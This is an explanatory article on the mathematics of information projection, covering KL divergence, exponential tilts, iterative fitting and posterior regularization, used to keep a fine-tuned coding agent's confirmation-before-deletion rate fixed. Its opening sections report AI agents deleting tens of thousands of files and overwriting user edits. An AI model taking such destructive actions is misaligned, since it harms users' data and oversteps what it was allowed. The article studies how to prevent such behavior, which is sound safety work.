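# Information projection in fine-tuning: enforcing behavioral constraints at minimal divergence

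## Policies, divergence and what it means to fix a behavior

An information projection replaces a probability distribution with the closest one that meets a stated condition, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, so the same operation applies to it. Fine-tuning, the further training a developer gives a model after its initial training, tends to shift many behaviors at once. An information projection defines the smallest change to the model that makes one chosen behavior never occur, occur at a set rate, or stay as it was. Methods based on this idea go by several names, including posterior regularization, maximum-entropy projection, constrained reinforcement learning and reward shaping.

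A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a user's computer. Suppose one asks the user for confirmation nine times in ten before it deletes files. Its developer is about to train it on a reward, a number that scores each attempt at a task, in this case by whether the finished code works. Asking for confirmation doesn't raise the score and may slow the work down, so training could well make the agent ask less often. The developer wants the agent to write better code and still ask as often as it did before training.

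The behavior matters in practice. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety testing, describes coding models that were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. In response, OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

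Such rates can still drift from one release to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoiding overwrites of user data, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83. The share of tasks completed correctly without an overwrite was 0.44 for both. OpenAI had relied on extra cautionary prompts for earlier models and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, so training may not explain the whole gap. On a separate test of general confirmations, seven models all scored between 0.91 and 0.94. These results don't isolate the effect of a single fine-tuning run, but they suggest that the changes at issue are often a few percentage points.

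### Policy and reference policy

A policy π(y|x) is a model treated as a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. For an agent, y is the whole run, including every command, question and reply. The model generates y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of y is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of a behavior is the sum of π(y|x) over the outputs that show it. "Nine times in ten" therefore means that, on prompts where the agent is going to delete something, the outputs containing a confirmation request have a total probability of 0.9.

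The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before the fine-tuning step in question. Often this is a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but developers can choose another. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing long training runs, used the best model so far instead of the original one for one phase of its experiments. For the confirmation habit, "as often as before" means as often as π_ref does it, so if the habit has already weakened when the developer chooses the reference, the target is the weaker rate.

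### Measuring the change

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p/q:

KL(p||q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the only thing to record about a run is whether the agent asks before deleting. The reference policy asks with probability 0.9, and after careless training the new policy asks with probability 0.5. Then

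KL(new||reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(reference||new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and it can be finite in one order and infinite in the other. If the new policy always asks, KL(new||reference) is ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, while KL(reference||new) is infinite, because the reference policy sometimes deletes without asking, which has probability zero under the new policy. If instead the reference policy never deletes without asking and the new one does so once in a million runs, KL(new||reference) is infinite.

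Fine-tuning with a reward usually penalizes KL(new||reference). The standard objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, is to maximize

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) )

where r is the reward, the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, and β is the price of one nat of divergence. The policy that maximizes this expression when no behavioral condition applies is the unconstrained optimum, π*. Relative to π_ref it has more probability on high-reward outputs.

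One reason for this order of arguments is that it makes the divergence easy to estimate. KL(new||reference) is an average under the policy in training, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out, and that policy is generating outputs anyway. For each output, the training program can subtract the reference policy's log-probability from the new policy's and use the difference as an estimate. A more important reason is that rewards can be flawed. The reward often comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, and a large policy can quickly find shortcuts in it, which *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) gives as the usual motive for the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs the reward model was trained on. This order also suits enforcing behavior because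 the divergence can stay finite when the new policy drops an output that the reference policy produces, as the 0.105 nats above show. Under the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite.

*ARMOR* notes that this same tolerance can let a model collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, because KL(new||reference) penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy but not the loss of valid ones. The penalty can also be too strict. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, it preserved factuality and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), but the model improved less at mathematics than one trained without it. The penalty grows without limit as a token's reference probability goes to zero, which discourages unfamiliar lines of reasoning.

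Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL term. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works from 2025 that got better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) acknowledges that the term can stop a policy from reaching the optimum, but says that training without any constraint often produces incoherent text. Part of the disagreement is probably due to differences in the reward, since a program that checks mathematical answers is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

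Even where developers keep the penalty, it depends on the policy's total divergence from the reference, so it does not protect any particular behavior. If we treat the fall from 0.88 to 0.83 in OpenAI's overwrite scores as a two-outcome change like the one above, with everything else about the outputs unchanged, KL(new||reference) is about 0.011 nats. A modest gain in reward can outweigh the resulting penalty. To preserve the behavior, the developer has to state it as a separate condition.

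### Four kinds of behavioral invariant

A behavioral invariant is a property of a policy's output distribution that fine-tuning must establish or leave unchanged. A denotes the set of outputs that show the behavior, and π(A|x) denotes their total probability under policy π given input x.

The simplest invariant is "never do it". If A contains every run in which the agent deletes files without asking, the condition is π(A|x) = 0. This is a hard constraint, meaning that every output must meet it. "Always do it" is the same condition, with A containing the outputs that lack the behavior. Testing can refute such an invariant but cannot prove it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of destructive actions in simulated office work was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra when neither model was given written instructions on when to pause for approval. Even zero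 failures in 300 independent runs would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of 1%.

An invariant can also set a rate. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) started from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that wrote biographies. Only 7.4% of these were about women, and they set a target of 50%. This rate constraint applies to the average over outputs, so no single biography satisfies or violates it. Rate constraints can be freely combined with constraints on every output. Khalifa and his co-authors also required that every biography be about, for example, an artist, and that half of the subjects be women.

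The developer of the coding agent wants instead to keep the old rate of confirmation requests while the rest of the agent's behavior changes. The condition is π(A|x) = π_ref(A|x), where A is now the set of runs that include a confirmation request. The wording of the request and the quality of the code may both change. The target rate here has to be measured, so errors in the measurement become errors in the target. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent correctly asked the user before 91.0% of relevant actions, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two predecessors. OpenAI adds that the 91.0% figure is too low because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

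It also matters whether the old rate must hold for each prompt or only on average. In the same evaluation, the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A developer who preserved only the overall 91% rate would have to accept a policy that asked less often before payments and made up the difference by asking more often before trivial actions.

Finally, a developer may want the same behavior on different wordings of a request. "Delete the old logs" and "could you clear out last month's logs?" should lead to a confirmation equally often. The condition π(A|x) = π(A|x′) requires the two probabilities to be equal without fixing their value. Because it links the policy's behavior on two prompts, it is harder to enforce one prompt at a time. OpenAI's fairness test for ChatGPT agent has a similar form. The user gives a name more common among men or among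 women, then makes the same request, and graders check whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

### Choosing among the policies that comply

Each invariant defines a constraint set C of all the distributions that satisfy it. This set is very large because a condition such as π(A|x) = 0.9 fixes only one number, while a distribution over possible runs still has an astronomical number of probabilities to choose.

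Many members of C are useless. Khalifa and colleagues note that a model can fully satisfy a hard constraint just by generating one acceptable sentence and nothing else. When they wanted text that a classifier would label "very positive", two of the methods they compared with their own mostly repeated one or two sentences that met the constraint. One method rewarded the model for outputs with a high probability under the target distribution, and all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a thank-you to readers for supporting journalism. The other used a reward with a KL penalty, the standard recipe described above, and two sentences made up almost 80% of its samples.

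Minimal divergence is the rule for choosing among the members of C. Suppose again that the reference policy asks for confirmation with probability 0.9, and that the developer now wants it always to ask. Scaling up the probabilities of all compliant outputs by the same factor gives a divergence of 0.105 nats from the reference. Always repeating one compliant output whose reference probability is one in a billion gives ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats. Khalifa and colleagues define their target as the distribution in C with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, so that it keeps the original's linguistic qualities. When the developer also wants the gains from the reward, it is natural to start from π* instead of π_ref and make the smallest change to π* that restores the old rate.

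The rule is conservative, so its result depends on the quality of the original policy. Behaviors the constraint does not mention, including bad ones, keep their old proportions. KL divergence also does not measure harm. Doubling the probability of a ruinous command increases the divergence by the same amount as doubling the probability of an equally rare, harmless phrase.

### Formulas and their costs

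A closed-form correction is an explicit formula for the constrained policy, or for a reward that produces it. Khalifa and colleagues give two examples. With hard constraints alone, the formula has no unknowns. It sets the probability of every offending output to zero and rescales the rest. With a rate constraint, the correction is "explicit up to multipliers" because its formula contains a multiplier, λ, that sets how strongly to favor outputs with the desired feature. They find λ numerically, by drawing a batch of samples from the original model and adjusting λ until the feature's reweighted average matches the target.

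Either kind of formula gives the relative weight of any two outputs, but no quick way to sample in those proportions. Computing the rescaling exactly would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible. Developers have to train a model to approximate the formula or correct outputs during generation, so a comparison of methods has to account for several kinds of overhead.

Divergence is the distance from the starting distribution, measured in nats. Lost reward is the gap in average reward between π* and the constrained policy. This gap may be near zero if asking for confirmation rarely affects the finished code, and large if the reward penalizes every pause.

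Measuring rates and fitting multipliers require samples, and so does estimating the divergence, which usually cannot be computed exactly. A rate near 0.9 estimated from 100 independent outputs has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to detect a five-point drop reliably; with 10,000 outputs, the error falls to 0.003. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still yield biased gradients, the quantities used to adjust the model, depending on how training uses the estimate. It also shows that some set-ups with biased gradients make training unstable or even cause it to collapse.

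Training computation includes running several models together. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* lists four: the policy in training, the copy that generates samples, the reference policy and the reward model. Inference computation is the extra work for each answer once the model is in use. A developer who enforces a ban by discarding offending outputs and sampling again needs about 1.1 samples per answer if the model complies nine times in ten, and about a thousand if it complies once in a thousand.

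## The nearest distribution that satisfies a constraint

For a given prompt, let q be a developer's starting policy and C the constraint set. The I-projection of q onto C is the distribution p in C that minimizes KL(p||q). Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, worked out its properties for convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. Hard constraints and rate constraints both give convex sets. For example, if two policies each ask for confirmation 90% of the time, so does a policy that chooses between them by coin flip.

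The M-projection swaps the arguments and minimizes KL(q||p) over the same set. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, show that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to data, is an M-projection in which q is the observed frequencies in the sample. Training a model to imitate example answers is therefore an M-projection of the examples onto the policies the network can represent. A developer who wants to enforce a constraint while keeping KL(new||reference) small needs the I-projection.

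The I-projection and M-projection can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a coding agent asks the user zero, one or two questions in a run, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.7 questions, and the developer wants it to be 1. The I-projection is about (0.339, 0.322, 0.339), and the M-projection is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). Their divergences KL(p||q) from the starting policy q are 0.0699 and 0.0710 nats, respectively.

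### Deriving the exponential tilt

Let f₁, …, f_k be features of an output, such as its number of questions or a 0/1 marker for a confirmation request. The constraint set contains every distribution p under which the average of each f_i equals a target α_i. To minimize KL(p||q) over this set, attach a multiplier λ_i to each target and another, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities add to one:

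L = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ) − Σ_i λ_i ( Σ_y p(y) f_i(y) − α_i ) + ν ( Σ_y p(y) − 1 )

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

log( p(y)/q(y) ) + 1 − Σ_i λ_i f_i(y) + ν = 0

The terms 1 and ν are the same for every output, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for p gives

p(y) = q(y) exp( Σ_i λ_i f_i(y) ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y q(y) exp( Σ_i λ_i f_i(y) )

This is an exponential tilt. In the example with questions, λ is about 0.458, so e^λ is about 1.58. The tilt multiplies the probability of a one-question run by 1.58 and that of a two-question run by 1.58², or 2.5. Dividing each result by Z, about 1.47, makes the probabilities add to one again.

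### Why the tilt is the nearest distribution

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. To check it, take any distribution c in C and compare its divergence from q with its divergence from the tilt p:

KL(c||q) − KL(c||p) = Σ_y c(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ) = Σ_i λ_i α_i − log Z

The last step works because log(p/q) is a sum of features plus a constant, and every member of C has the same feature averages. The right-hand side therefore has the same value for every c. Choosing c = p shows that this value is KL(p||q), which gives the Pythagorean identity:

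KL(c||q) = KL(c||p) + KL(p||q)

Since KL(c||p) is positive unless c equals p, the tilt is the unique nearest member of C. The identity also gives the exact excess divergence of any other compliant policy. The M-projection above is 0.0011 nats from the I-projection, which is the difference between 0.0699 and 0.0710.

The name comes from an analogy in which KL divergence takes the place of squared distance, and q, its projection and any other member of C form a right triangle. Csiszár warns that the analogy is limited because KL divergence isn't a true distance. He proved the results without Lagrange multipliers, partly by using an analogue of the parallelogram identity. For a convex set not defined by fixed averages, the Pythagorean identity becomes an inequality, with the left side at least as large as the right. He also constructed a case with infinitely many constraints on a continuous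 range of outcomes where even fixed averages give only the inequality. That case does not arise for a language model with a cap on output length, because it has finitely many outputs.

A nearest distribution exists whenever C is closed (it contains the limits of its sequences) and at least one member has finite divergence from q. The second condition fails if the constraint requires behavior that has probability zero under q, because reweighting can make a rare behavior common but can't create a new one.

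Csiszár and Shields also prove that the I-projection gives positive probability to every output that both q and at least one member of C can produce. Raising an output's probability from exactly zero lowers the divergence at an infinite rate, so a distribution that unnecessarily drops an output can't be the nearest. A policy that complies by repeating one acceptable sentence is therefore not the I-projection unless that sentence is the only acceptable output.

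The identity also lets a developer add requirements later. Projecting q onto the set of policies with certain fixed averages, and then onto a smaller set inside it, gives the same policy as projecting q directly onto the smaller set. According to Csiszár and Shields, KL is the only divergence among the f-divergences, a broad class, for which this always holds.

An older form of the same idea is the maximum-entropy principle. As Gaifman (2012) recounts in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 for choosing a starting probability distribution when only certain averages are known. Jaynes's rule is to pick the distribution p with the highest entropy H(p), which is the most spread-out one. If u is the uniform distribution over N outputs, then KL(p||u) = log N − H(p), so maximizing entropy means I-projecting the uniform distribution.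 In Gaifman's account, later writers used the principle to update an existing probability distribution. Fine-tuning needs this second version because the starting model already writes fluently, whereas strings of tokens drawn from a uniform distribution would almost all be gibberish.

### Hard constraints and fixed rates

For a hard constraint, let E be the set of acceptable outputs and q(E) the probability that an output from q is already acceptable. The I-projection p is q conditioned on E, which drops every output outside E and rescales the rest. Every remaining output has the same ratio p/q = 1/q(E), so the divergence is log(1/q(E)), a formula that also appears in the lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing, Large Deviations*. Removing an event with probability 1% gives a divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Forcing an event with probability 0.23% to occur every time gives a divergence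 of −ln 0.0023, or about 6.1 nats.

The solution is just as explicit when the developer divides all outputs into non-overlapping blocks B₁, …, B_k and fixes the probability α_i of each:

p(y) = q(y) · α_i / q(B_i) for every y in B_i

To see why, split the divergence into a part between blocks and a part within them:

KL(p||q) = Σ_i α_i log( α_i / q(B_i) ) + Σ_i α_i KL( p(·|B_i) || q(·|B_i) )

The targets fix the first sum. The second sum is zero when outputs in the same block keep their old relative probabilities, as the formula ensures. The divergence with its arguments reversed splits in the same way, so the M-projection gives the same answer here, provided that no target is zero.

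Philosophers call this block rescaling Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for uncertain evidence. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give the example of a listener who hears Shakespeare on the radio and thinks the voice is probably Laurence Olivier's but possibly John Gielgud's. The listener has a new probability for each actor but no definite fact to condition on. Conditioning is the special case in which one block gets probability 1.

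When used to update beliefs, the rule is right only if the evidence leaves the relative probabilities within each block unchanged, and Diaconis and Zabell say that mathematics can't settle whether it does. A developer similarly has to judge whether the proportions within each block should stay the same. If a model's few biographies of women are mostly about actresses, block rescaling will produce more biographies of women but keep the same mix of professions. To change the mix, the developer has to add a constraint on profession.

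With two blocks, an event and its complement, the rule is an exponential tilt whose multiplier has a formula:

λ = log( α/(1−α) ) − log( q(A)/(1−q(A)) )

In words, λ is the target log-odds minus the current log-odds. Take the GPT-2 model from the first section, which wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies when the target was 50%. The correction multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 0.5/0.074, or 6.76, and that of every other biography by 0.5/0.926, or 0.54. The ratio of these factors is 12.5, so λ = ln 12.5 ≈ 2.53. The price is

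0.5 ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.955 − 0.308 ≈ 0.65 nats

Other changes of a single rate have the following prices.

| Starting probability | Target | λ | Price in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| 7.4% | 50% | 2.53 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0% | −∞ | 0.01 |
| 0.23% | 100% | +∞ | 6.1 |

Small changes to the rate of a behavior require very little divergence. Near the starting rate, the minimum divergence is approximately the square of the change divided by twice the variance, a special case of a result in Csiszár and Shields. Raising a 90% rate by five points takes about 29 times as much divergence as raising it by one point. Banning rare behavior also takes little divergence, but requiring it takes much more. In their single-word experiments, Khalifa and colleagues required GPT-2 to include a given word in every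 text. "US" originally appeared in 0.7% of texts and "amusing" in 0.006%, so the minimum divergences are about 5.0 and 9.7 nats.

Csiszár ends his paper by observing that the multiplier λ is the rate at which the minimum divergence changes as the target changes. When the share of biographies about women is 50%, raising it by one more percentage point would increase the minimum divergence by roughly 0.01 × 2.53, or 0.025 nats.

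### Averages, floors and ceilings

Many features aren't yes-or-no properties. A developer may want to control the average length of an answer, its average score from a toxicity classifier, or the number of questions in a run. The I-projection is still an exponential tilt, but λ usually has no formula. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, find it by maximizing

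Σ_i λ_i α_i − log Z(λ)

This function is concave, so a numerical search can't get stuck at a lower peak. Its slope in the direction of λ_i is α_i minus the average of f_i under the tilt, so it is zero exactly when the constraint holds. In practice, Z has to be estimated from samples of q.

A finite λ can meet the target only if the target lies strictly inside the attainable range. If a run can include at most two questions, no finite λ will make the average exactly 2, because every tilt leaves some probability on runs with fewer. As λ grows without limit, the tilted policy approaches the policy that always asks two, which is the I-projection for that hard constraint. Khalifa and colleagues therefore handle hard and rate constraints with the same code, using a large finite λ in place of an infinite one.

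A neural network may also be unable to represent the tilt exactly. Smith and colleagues distinguish the nearest distribution overall from the nearest one their model can produce, and argue that the two will be close if the model is expressive enough. The identity and the formulas for the minimum divergence apply to the nearest distribution overall.

Developers often want a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value. Suppose a model must ask for confirmation at least 90% of the time. If q already meets this requirement, it is its own I-projection, so λ and the divergence are both zero. If q's rate is only 50%, the I-projection raises it to exactly 90%, and λ is 2.20, the same as for an exact target. Any policy with a rate above 90% could be mixed with a little of q, which would reduce its divergence from q while still meeting the requirement.

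Here the Pythagorean inequality replaces the identity. The policy that always asks, obtained by conditioning q on a confirmation request, has a divergence from q of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Its divergence from the I-projection is 0.105 nats, and the I-projection's divergence from q is 0.368 nats, so the two sum to 0.473 nats, which is less than 0.693.

### Overlapping partitions

Block rescaling handles one partition at a time, but a developer may want to fix two rates at once. Suppose an agent's runs fall into the following groups:

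| | Runs tests | Doesn't run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Doesn't ask | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The developer wants the agent to ask in 90% of runs and to test its code in 80%. Rescaling the rows, by 1.8 and 0.2, brings asking to 90% and testing to 74%. Rescaling the columns then brings testing to 80%, but pushes asking up to 91.7%. Another row correction leaves testing at 79.0%, so the errors are shrinking. Repeating the two steps leads to the I-projection:

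| | Runs tests | Doesn't run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting | 0.773 | 0.127 |
| Doesn't ask | 0.027 | 0.073 |

This procedure is iterative proportional fitting. Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits it to W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who published it in 1940. Each step is an I-projection onto the set of distributions with the right row totals or the set with the right column totals. Csiszár proved that, for any finite set of outputs, the sequence converges to the I-projection onto the intersection of these sets, as long as some distribution satisfies all the constraints and gives probability only to outputs that q can produce. Earlier proofs either required every starting probability to be positive or contained gaps.

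Each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, so the odds ratio stays at (0.40 × 0.40)/(0.10 × 0.10) = 16, and asking and testing remain as strongly associated as before. Meeting both targets requires a divergence of 0.380 nats. The asking target alone requires 0.368, so the testing target adds only 0.012. Agents that ask also tend to test in this example, so correcting the asking rate also moves the testing rate most of the way to its target.

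Sometimes one pass is enough. In a hypothetical criminal case from Diaconis and Zabell, four defendants are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence then suggests an 80% chance that the thief is left-handed, and further evidence suggests a 70% chance that the thief is a woman. One of the two left-handed defendants is a woman, and so is one of the two right-handed ones. The traits are therefore independent under the starting probabilities, so the second update leaves the 80% unchanged and the order of the updates doesn't matter.

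Overlap also means that checking which floors the starting policy violates is not enough to tell which multipliers will be positive. Suppose the developer of the coding agent had required it to ask in at least 90% of runs and to test in at least 70%. The starting policy violates both requirements, but correcting the first raises testing to 74%, so the second multiplier is zero.

For features that don't form partitions, Csiszár and Shields describe generalized iterative scaling. It first rewrites the features so that they are never negative and add up to one for every output. Each round then adjusts for all the constraints together by multiplying each output's weight by a weighted geometric mean of the ratios of target to current feature averages.

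### When the constraint is independence

Some constraints, such as independence between two attributes, don't fix an average. Suppose 45% of the biographies a model writes are about women who are artists, 45% are about men who aren't, 5% are about women who aren't, and 5% are about men who are. The developer wants the subject's gender to be independent of whether the subject is an artist.

The set of distributions that satisfy this condition is not convex. A model that writes only about women artists satisfies it, as does a model that writes only about men who aren't artists, because neither attribute varies within either model. But an equal mixture of the two violates it, because gender then predicts profession perfectly.

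The M-projection still has a simple formula. Write the candidate as p(a,b) = u(a)v(b), where a is the gender and b the profession. Then

KL(q||p) = I(q) + KL(q₁||u) + KL(q₂||v)

where q₁ and q₂ are the model's current distributions of gender and profession, called its marginals, and I(q) is their mutual information, a measure of how strongly they are associated. The candidate affects only the last two terms, and both are zero when u = q₁ and v = q₂. The M-projection is therefore the product of the marginals, with a probability of 25% for each of the four groups.

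The I-projection has no general formula. For a fixed v, the best u is proportional to exp( Σ_b v(b) log q(a,b) ), and the best v depends on u in the same way, so the two equations must be solved together. Course slides from McGill University's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* present this as the naive mean-field problem, a standard approximation in statistics, and note that its objective is not convex. Alternating between the two equations can lead to different solutions depending on the starting point.

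In the biography example, the equations have three solutions, in which women and artists each make up 50%, 75% or 25% of the subjects. The first solution is the product of the marginals and has a KL(p||q) of 0.511 nats. The other two have a KL(p||q) of 0.498 nats each, so there are two nearest distributions, and neither keeps the original 50% share of women. A developer who asked only for independence could end up with a model that writes about women 75% of the time.

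A practical remedy is to fix the marginals as well. If the developer wants independence and also wants women and artists to remain at 50% each, all four groups have a target of 25%. The problem then becomes block rescaling, which has an explicit solution, and the resulting divergence is only 0.013 nats above the true minimum.

### Combining the projection with a reward

So far the starting policy q could be anything. When there is a reward r, it is the unconstrained optimum, which has an explicit formula:

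π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

This is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with the reward as the feature and 1/β as the multiplier. To show that it is optimal, take any policy π and expand its divergence from π* on one prompt:

KL(π||π*) = E_π[ log π − log π_ref − r/β + log Z ] = KL(π||π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π||π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

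The left side is the standard fine-tuning objective. On the right, log Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when KL(π||π*) is zero, which means π = π*. If the policy must also belong to a constraint set C, maximizing the objective means minimizing KL(π||π*) over C, so the best policy in C is the I-projection of π* onto C. This holds even when C is not convex, although several policies may then be equally good.

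The identity also expresses the effect of the correction in units of reward. Suppose π* asks for confirmation half the time and the developer wants to restore the old rate of 90%. The corrected policy diverges from π* by 0.368 nats, so with β = 0.1 the objective falls by 0.037. Average reward can fall by more, because any move back toward π_ref reduces the objective's divergence penalty and offsets part of the lost reward.

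With a rate constraint on a feature f, the two tilts combine:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β + λ f(x,y) ) / Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) is the new normalizer. If the reward depended only on whether the agent asks, restoring the old rate of asking would cancel the reward's effect and return exactly π_ref. With an ordinary reward, the constraint preserves everything the reward changes among runs with the same value of f, such as the quality of their code.

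The same identity connects a fixed KL penalty with a fixed KL budget. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) maximizes reward subject to a limit on KL(π||π_ref) and shows that the solution is again π_ref tilted by the reward, with the strength of the tilt chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget. It also shows that if a policy stays within the budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β, where 1/β is the strength of the optimal tilt. For example, if β = 0.1, a policy within the budget whose average reward is 0.01 below the best possible diverges from the optimal policy by at most 0.1 nats.

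### One multiplier or one for each prompt

Let ρ(x) be the share of prompts that are x. If a constraint applies only to the average over prompts, the problem is to minimize

Σ_x ρ(x) KL( p(·|x) || q(·|x) ) subject to Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y p(y|x) f(x,y) = α

The single constraint has a single multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative to zero cancels the weight ρ(x), which appears in both the divergence and the constraint. Every prompt therefore gets the same tilt, exp(λf), although each has its own normalizer. λ is the extra divergence needed per unit increase in the rate, at the margin. If it differed between prompts, the developer could reach the same rate with less divergence by correcting less where it is high and more where it is low.

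When a constraint applies to each prompt, each prompt has its own multiplier, λ(x). Yang and colleagues likewise set a divergence budget for each prompt, so the strength of their tilt has to be solved for on each one.

Suppose half of an agent's deletions involve the user's documents and half involve temporary files. Under the reference policy, the agent asks before deleting in 90% of the document cases and 50% of the temporary-file cases, or 70% overall. Under π*, these rates fall to 80% and 20%. We can describe the agent's behavior in three ways.

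| Policy | Documents | Temporary files | Average | λ | Price from π* in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 80% | 20% | 50% | none | 0 |
| Average restored | 93.3% | 46.7% | 70% | 1.25 for both | 0.125 |
| Each rate restored | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.81 and 1.39 | 0.130 |

The shared multiplier adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases. This restores the average, but the agent now asks about documents more often than it used to and about temporary files less often. Restoring each rate separately requires slightly more divergence because it is a stricter condition.

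The per-prompt version is easier to write down, however. For a yes-or-no behavior, each λ(x) is the difference between the target and current log-odds on that prompt. The shared λ solves an equation that involves every prompt and generally has no formula. But the per-prompt version requires the developer to know how often the current policy shows the behavior on each prompt.

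## Posterior regularization: projecting during learning

An I-projection identifies the distribution a developer wants, but the developer still has to train a model to produce it. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) built the projection into the training loop in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. Their models are much simpler than today's language models and have hidden variables, which are unlabeled quantities that help explain the data. In their running example, the data are sentences and the hidden variables are the words' parts of speech. The user has few or no labeled sentences but knows that each sentence should contain a verb.

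### Project, then fit

Let X be the observed sentences, Y a labeling of all their words, and θ the model's parameters. L(θ) is the log-probability of X under the model, and p_θ(Y|X) is the model's posterior, meaning its beliefs about the labels given the sentences. The constraint set C contains every distribution q over labelings whose feature averages stay within chosen limits, E_q[f(X,Y)] ≤ b. To set a minimum, the user puts a minus sign in front of the feature. Posterior regularization maximizes

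J(θ) = L(θ) − min_{q in C} KL( q(Y) || p_θ(Y|X) )

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Project: find the q in C that minimizes KL(q||p_θ(Y|X)).
2. Fit: choose the θ that maximizes the average of log p_θ(X,Y) under q.

The first step is an I-projection of the model's posterior, and the second is an M-projection onto the distributions the model can represent. Without the constraint, q would equal the model's posterior, and the procedure would be expectation maximization (EM), the standard way to train such models. Neither step can lower J, but training may stop at a local maximum. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009) derived the same algorithm from the maximum-entropy principle in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*.

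The projected distribution is an exponential tilt, q(Y) = p_θ(Y|X) exp(−λ·f(X,Y))/Z(λ), with a minus sign because the limits are maximums. To find λ, the program maximizes the dual objective

−b·λ − log Z(λ), over λ ≥ 0

The dual problem has one unknown per constraint, whereas the original problem has one per labeling. Once these unknowns, the multipliers, are found, q has an explicit formula. There is no formula for the final θ, because each refit changes the distribution that the next step projects.

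Suppose a model labels the three words of a sentence independently and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.6, and the user wants it to be at least 1. The projection multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by 2.08, so λ is 0.73 and the new probabilities are 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47. The expected number of verbs is now 1, but the sentence still has a 28% chance of having no verb, since the constraint applies only to the expected number.

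### Soft constraints

Users can write constraints that no distribution satisfies or that are only approximately true. Ganchev and colleagues therefore allow some violation, called slack, and the user either limits or penalizes its size. Limiting the violation to ε subtracts ε‖λ‖ from the dual objective, where ‖λ‖ measures the size of the multipliers in a way that depends on how the user measures violations. A penalty of σ per unit of violation does not change the dual objective but requires ‖λ‖ ≤ σ.

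If the penalty applies to the sum of the violations, no multiplier can exceed σ. A multiplier is the rate at which divergence increases as its constraint is tightened, so σ is the most divergence the method will add per unit of improvement. With σ = 0.5 in the verb example, λ reaches its limit of 0.5 and the expected number of verbs in the sentence is 0.86.

### Why some projections are cheap

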